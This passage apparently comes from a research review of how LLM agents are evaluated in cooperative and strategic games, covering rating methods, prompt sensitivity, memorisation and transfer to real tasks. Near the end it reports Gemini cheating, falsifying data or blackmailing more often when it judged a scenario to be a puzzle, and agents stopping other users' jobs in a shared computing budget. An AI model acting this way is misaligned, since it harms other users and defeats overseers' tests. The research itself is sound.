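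Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, propose a rating that does not change when an evaluator adds exact copies of an existing model. They treat each model as an option that a player could choose. The method then looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint pattern of choices from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single option. If there are several, it selects the most stable, in which even the least costly switch costs as much as possible. The rating of option *a* is the average change in a player's payoff from switching to it:

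*r*(*a*) = Σₓ σ(*x*) [*G*(*a*, *x*₋) − *G*(*x*)].

Here *x* is a combination of choices, σ(*x*) is its probability in the selected pattern, *x*₋ contains the other players' choices in *x*, and *G* is the player's payoff. The rating is at most zero, and higher is better.

In the stag hunt, the selected pattern has both players hunting stag with probability 2/3 and both hunting hare with probability 1/3. A player who always hunted stag would lose 2 points whenever the partner hunted hare, which gives stag a rating of −2/3. Hare has the same rating, because a player who always hunted hare would lose 1 point whenever the partner hunted stag. Adding more stag hunters leaves both ratings unchanged. The ratings do not measure what is good for the group, since they are equal even though two stag hunters earn twice as much as two hare hunters. The guarantee covers only exact copies, so the two versions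 of Gemini could still affect the ratings.

Self-play uses only one model, but that is still a choice of opponents, and often a favourable one. Piatti and colleagues tested a less favourable population by adding a greedy newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had already played for three months. Across GovSim's three settings, the survival rate was 33%, compared with 53% in the standard version. Each agent's average take fell from 66 to 35 units of the resource, and equality fell from 94% to 72%.

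Willis and colleagues measured welfare for many mixtures of agents with selfish and collective instructions. In the public goods game, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini agents did much worse once the share with collective instructions fell to about 40%. Groups of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite agents did well even when all had selfish instructions. But when 64 Gemini agents shared a resource, welfare efficiency reached only 50% even if all had collective instructions. A test with one mixture, one group size or one game would miss some of these differences.

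### What a useful report should contain

A report on a group of agents should first state what ends a game, whether an agent the group expels counts as a loss, and what 0% and 100% mean. It should then give the raw results, including how often the whole group failed, how often it lost only some of its members, and where those members ranked at the start. If the game has a resource or a target, the report should also compare how much the agents used or contributed with the best the group could have done.

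Huynh and colleagues recommend varying the incentives and the partners, testing mixed groups, and comparing individual payoffs with the group's. They also recommend counting payments made after the outcome is settled, which can reveal waste in a group that reaches its target every time.

Where researchers can calculate equilibria, they should report the best and the worst, and whether the agents' play was close to either. A comparison with a reference policy should include the policy's own results, its error rate and its results with no errors. If a conclusion depends on which reference is used, researchers should report both versions.

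The report should also state how many independent games it is based on. Ten runs of the energy game, each with four agents and 24 rounds, contain 960 sets of choices, but the agents in a run draw on the same reserve and each round affects the next. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore count each run as one observation, which gives them ten.

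## Do the results survive a change of wording or setting?

More runs make an estimate more precise, but only for the prompt used. If reversing the order in which two actions are listed can make a cooperative model uncooperative, its cooperation score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### Five games with known human results

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, built a benchmark called SILICA to test this. It has five parts, each with published results from people:

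- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two players choose ten times. Across studies, people cooperate 20% to 50% of the time on average.
- **Public goods.** Four players get 20 points in each of ten rounds, and each point contributed returns 0.4 points to every player. People contribute about half their points at first and about 15% by the end.
- **Bargaining.** In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and both get nothing if the other rejects it. People offer 40 on average. This part also includes two games about giving and trust.
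- **Money requests.** Each player asks for 11 to 20 points and gets them, plus 20 more for asking for exactly one less than the other player. People most often ask for 17.
- **Naming game.** Groups of 24 try to settle on one of ten names. Human groups always do.

Bin Tareaf ran 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 9,115 times in total. Each model fits on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

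The models resembled people mainly at the start of a game. In the first round of the public goods game, 8 of 11 models contributed about as much as people do. By the last round none did, because seven had raised their contributions, three had not changed them and one had lowered them. No model's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was within the human range. Letting players pay to punish one another raises contributions among people, but it lowered them for four of the nine models that could be compared.

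### Changes of form and changes of content

Bin Tareaf then changed one feature of the prompt at a time. Each comparison tested one model in one game under one change. Presenting the same information in another form, such as a table instead of a sentence, shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing what the agents were told or how they ran, for example by giving them a selfish personality or a shorter memory, shifted behaviour in 56 of 111.

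Some of the eight shifts were very large. Swapping the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. Groups of Phi-3 agents agreed on a name in 90% of runs when a sentence described their personality, but in no runs when a table described it.

The figure of 8 in 71 probably understates how often form matters. Each altered prompt had only ten runs, and the statistical test was strict because it corrected for multiple comparisons, so it could easily have missed moderate shifts.

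The figure of 56 in 111 is harder to interpret because it covers some changes that should affect cooperation and others that arguably should not. Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B were following instructions when they stopped cooperating after the prompt gave them a selfish personality. But this group of changes also includes an instruction to reason step by step, which lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points even though it adds no information about the game.

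### When the familiar answer stops paying

A model may play a well-known game sensibly because it follows the incentives or because its training data describe how people play it. To separate these explanations, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour was no longer the profitable one. In the altered ultimatum game, for example, a player who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing.

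In the standard game, a player who wants points should accept any offer, but people often reject offers below about a third of the total. In the altered game, the player should reject anything below 40. A model that follows the incentives and one that repeats the human pattern would both reject 20 and accept 45, so they would differ only on offers between 30 and 40. In the original design, the same model made the offers and answered them, and seven of nine models never received an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same schedule of offers, from 10 to 50.

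In the table, a model's threshold is the highest offer it typically rejected.

| Response when rejecting paid 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| **Threshold at 37, the highest offer below 40** | R1-Distill |
| **Threshold rose** | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| **Threshold fell** | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral-7B (50 to 45) |
| **Threshold appeared for the first time** | Qwen3-32B (at 30) |
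| **Threshold did not move** | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma-2 |
| **No clear threshold** | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 |

Bin Tareaf counts only R1-Distill as fully following the incentives. That may be too harsh on Qwen2.5-7B, since a player who rejects 40 points and receives 40 instead loses nothing. R1-Distill was the only model trained for reasoning, but one small model is too little evidence that this training caused the difference.

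Qwen3-32B shows the clearest sign of a memorised pattern. It began rejecting low offers only when rejecting them earned more, but it stopped rejecting once offers reached about a third of the total, as people do. It accepted offers of 33 and 37 even though rejecting them would have earned more. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating always earns more, the same model always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of last rounds. Defecting at the end is familiar from the standard game but makes no sense with these payoffs.

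Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5-7B rejected almost every offer even in the standard game. A researcher who looked only at average rejection rates in the altered game could wrongly conclude that Qwen3-8B was repeating a known result and that the other two were following the incentives.

### Do conventions come from training data?

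The same doubt applies to the naming game, in which Ashery and colleagues found that groups of agents settle on a shared word. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may simply be reproducing published experiments. They showed 14 models the game's instructions and asked each whether it recognised the game. Most identified a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice was the best move. Many also predicted that the players would converge on one choice.

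Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation makes agreement likely by design, because after a match its program keeps only the matching word in each agent's list. Ashery and colleagues reply that this rule is a standard part of the game and could even hinder agreement, since different pairs may keep different words.

The reply makes three main points against memorisation. First, when asked, every model answered that it was playing against one partner, so it was not recalling the published experiments with whole populations. Second, a few committed agents could overturn an established word, which would not happen if the others were repeating memorised answers. Third, the favoured words differ between models, and some Llama groups abandoned a word they had all agreed on, which they would not have learned from published experiments.

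These points make it unlikely that the agents memorised the outcome, but the agents may still have learned the method from their training data. An agent that repeats a word after a success and reconsiders after failures can help a population agree without knowing that the population exists. The reply accepts that models may infer such a rule from what they already know, but argues that agreement still has to emerge from many separate meetings.

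Bin Tareaf's results show that details of an experiment's design can easily mislead. In SILICA's first version of the naming game, six models reached agreement after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the program could detect it. For the five models whose records survived, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first 20 meetings. The design could have produced these matches, which looked like agreement without any negotiation, because every agent saw the names in the same order and the program replaced unreadable answers with the first name.

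Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the names in a different order and replaced unreadable answers with a random name. Seven of the eight models still agreed in every run. The five fastest models now needed 75 to 129 meetings, and Gemma-2 needed 250 instead of 130. Qwen2.5-7B agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. Most models still settled on the same name, so they shared a preference for the name itself and not just for its position. They needed some negotiation, but far fewer meetings than simple simulated agents without such preferences, which took about 2,076.

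Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the list for every agent, so list order does not explain their results. Shared preferences, wherever the models acquired them, may explain much of the speed of convergence in both studies.

SILICA also includes a version of the naming game that rewards mismatches. Bin Tareaf reports that this change did not reverse the finding that conventions form, and counts that as a sign of robustness. But if the agents are supposed to earn points, continuing to agree when the game rewards mismatches would be a failure.

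Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on an entirely new game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) adds that researchers should first check that the game's payoffs and names do not appear in large public training datasets. SILICA's altered games are partly new, but a model could still recognise the games they are based on.

### One personality in three formats

SILICA's models were small, but changing a prompt's format can also affect larger ones. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had four models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt described each agent as strategic and eager to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this description as prose, as a list or as a table, with 30 runs of each. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with the prose version and 23% with the list.

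They also changed how the prompt described the game and presented past rounds. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| | Format of the personality | Description of the game | Format of past rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 75 | 19 | 6 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 78 | 3 | 3 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 36 | 9 | 14 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 8 | 9 | 1 |

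Both of Gemini's smaller figures could be due to chance, and so could Claude's and DeepSeek's figures for past rounds. The differences in the first column are large enough to reverse a ranking. For example, a model that cooperated 60% of the time with every format would look less cooperative than GPT-5.2 in one test and far more cooperative in another.

Three of the models were more sensitive to format when they played a copy of themselves than when they played simple programs. Changing from prose to a list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four simple programs and by 75 points against a copy. Retaliation is a likely reason, as in the games with long memories. DeepSeek's cooperation, however, shifted 9 points less against a copy. Testing one agent against fixed opponents therefore can't show how much a change of format will affect a group.

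In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the same team proposes matching the amount of testing to the strength of the claim. A study that only suggests a hypothesis should show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt or model. One that explains why cooperation arises needs broader tests, and one that recommends a policy needs the most testing. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend testing several neutral versions of a prompt and different system prompts (the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour).

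### Business partners and friends

The story told about the players can change cooperation even more than the format does. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) compares games described as a business meeting with the same games described as a conversation between friends. The researchers took their figures from charts in a 2024 study by Lorè and Heydari rather than running models themselves, and the models in that study are now old. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

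| | Prisoner's dilemma, business | Prisoner's dilemma, friends | Stag hunt, business | Stag hunt, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 9% | 32% | 17% | 34% |
| **GPT-4** | 0% | 99% | 82% | 100% |
| **LLaMa-2** | 3% | 91% | 57% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 changed least in the prisoner's dilemma, but this doesn't show that it understood the game better, because a model that ignored the payoffs could also get a perfect score for consistency.

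These shifts may also be reasonable. Someone who cares about a friend's payoff has a reason to cooperate that the game's stated payoffs leave out. Whether an assistant should behave this way depends on its user's instructions. If the user wants the best price, the assistant shouldn't concede more because the seller's message sounds friendly.

### Errors that look like strategy

Sometimes an apparent strategy comes from the software that records the answers. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found several such errors in the first version of their own benchmark. A limit on answer length caused some models to return nothing, and the program silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. This invalidated the published profile of one model, Kimi K2. In a game where two players try to say the same word, 36% of the recorded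 moves came from this kind of error.

The researchers had also compared bluffing with the wrong equilibrium rate, 34%. In the equilibrium they later calculated for the actual game, players with low numbers bluff 67% of the time. Correcting a separate error reversed their finding about wording. A new description of the game left Claude Haiku's bluffing at about 59% but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8% to at least 65%.

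An evaluator can catch the first kind of error by reporting how many answers the program could not read and leaving them out of the scores. Otherwise, a model that reaches its output limit while reasoning may appear to always cooperate or always defect.

### Do models know they are in an experiment?

Models usually recognise these games. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) reviews 576 simulations from 350 papers. The researchers showed the instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what each experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 65% of all cases, 84% of cases involving strategic games and social dilemmas, and 91% of those involving public goods or shared resources. Older models answered correctly in 51% of cases in a pilot review of only 39 papers.

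There is much less evidence that recognising a game changes how a model plays it. In separate sessions, Bin Tareaf asked SILICA's models to name the games, and their answers predicted none of the measures of behaviour. But the comparison included only 12 small models, so it could have missed any relationship that wasn't strong.

Evidence from other tests suggests that models could behave either better or worse when they recognise a scenario as artificial. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* describes scenarios in which Gemini could cheat, falsify data or blackmail someone. Gemini behaved unethically less often than usual when it treated the scenario in its reasoning as a safety test or a trap, and more often when it treated it as a puzzle or a simulation. This is a correlation, and none of the scenarios was a game with a payoff table.

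A payoff table probably looks more like a puzzle than a safety test to a model. A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma might defect because that is the textbook answer, or cooperate because it thinks the researchers are testing its goodwill. A better test would give one model the same incentives twice, once as a textbook game and once within an ordinary task, and record what it does and whether it suspects it is in an experiment.

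### Stand-ins for people and tests of agents

Some researchers use these games to predict how people would behave, and others use them to learn how AI agents will behave. If the agents don't behave like people, that undermines the first use but not necessarily the second.

In the public goods game, for instance, people's contributions fall over time. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that models' contributions stayed level or rose, regardless of model size. Bin Tareaf found the same for 10 of 11 models. A government that used such agents to predict responses to a voluntary scheme could badly overestimate how long citizens would keep contributing. But a company whose own agents share a budget might welcome the same behaviour.

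Other differences from people leave the agents themselves worse off. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compared agents with 240 people in a traffic game. After they all received the same warning, the agents kept avoiding the less crowded road. None of the agents averaged less than 60 minutes, while 129 of the people did. The researchers think copies of one model reacted alike to the same information. When agents made up most of a mixed group, they had higher travel costs than the people in it. These agents would be poor stand-ins for commuters, and letting many copies of one model choose routes could also raise travel costs for those who rely on them.

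Sensitivity to the order of two actions undermines both purposes, but memorisation affects them differently. A model that repeats a published result provides no new evidence about people. A memorised habit is still real behaviour in an agent, but it may disappear in a task that doesn't resemble the published game.

Most of SILICA's human results come from students in Europe, North America and Israel, and offers in the ultimatum game vary considerably between cultures. A model that does not match the averages from these results might still resemble people elsewhere.

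### From a game score to a deployed agent

A game score would be useful to an operator if it predicted how agents behave in real work. Affonso notes that nobody has tested whether the patterns in the study's 38 games carry over to conversations with real money at stake. Affonso also planned to vary the stories and goals in the prompts but did not do so at scale.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. It had 41 models play six games, with 50 simulations per model, and reports that the resulting profiles predict how well teams of agents perform in scientific work. More capable models could simply do better at both the games and the scientific work, so a profile is worth measuring only if it improves on a prediction from general ability.

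Other studies test agents in realistic tasks. In Paliskara and colleagues' study of a shared computing budget, users indicated how important a job was only by mentioning its deadline and the consequences of missing it, so agents had to infer the stakes that a payoff table would have listed. Some agents never acted, and others stopped other users' jobs. Neither behavior could have occurred in a standard public goods game, which makes every player choose in every round and doesn't let players interfere with one another.

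To link the two kinds of test, researchers could measure many models in a game with several wordings, then predict how the same models will rank in a realistic task with similar incentives. They should publish the prediction before running the task and check it on models they did not use to develop it. Finally, they could compare the prediction with records from deployed agents, such as how often the agents exceed a shared limit or delay other users.

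Users' instructions could weaken even a well-tested link between the game and the task. Affonso cites an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with 79% to 98% of requests to act dishonestly, compared with 42% for people. Both the game and the task should therefore include the kinds of instructions real users give, even selfish ones.
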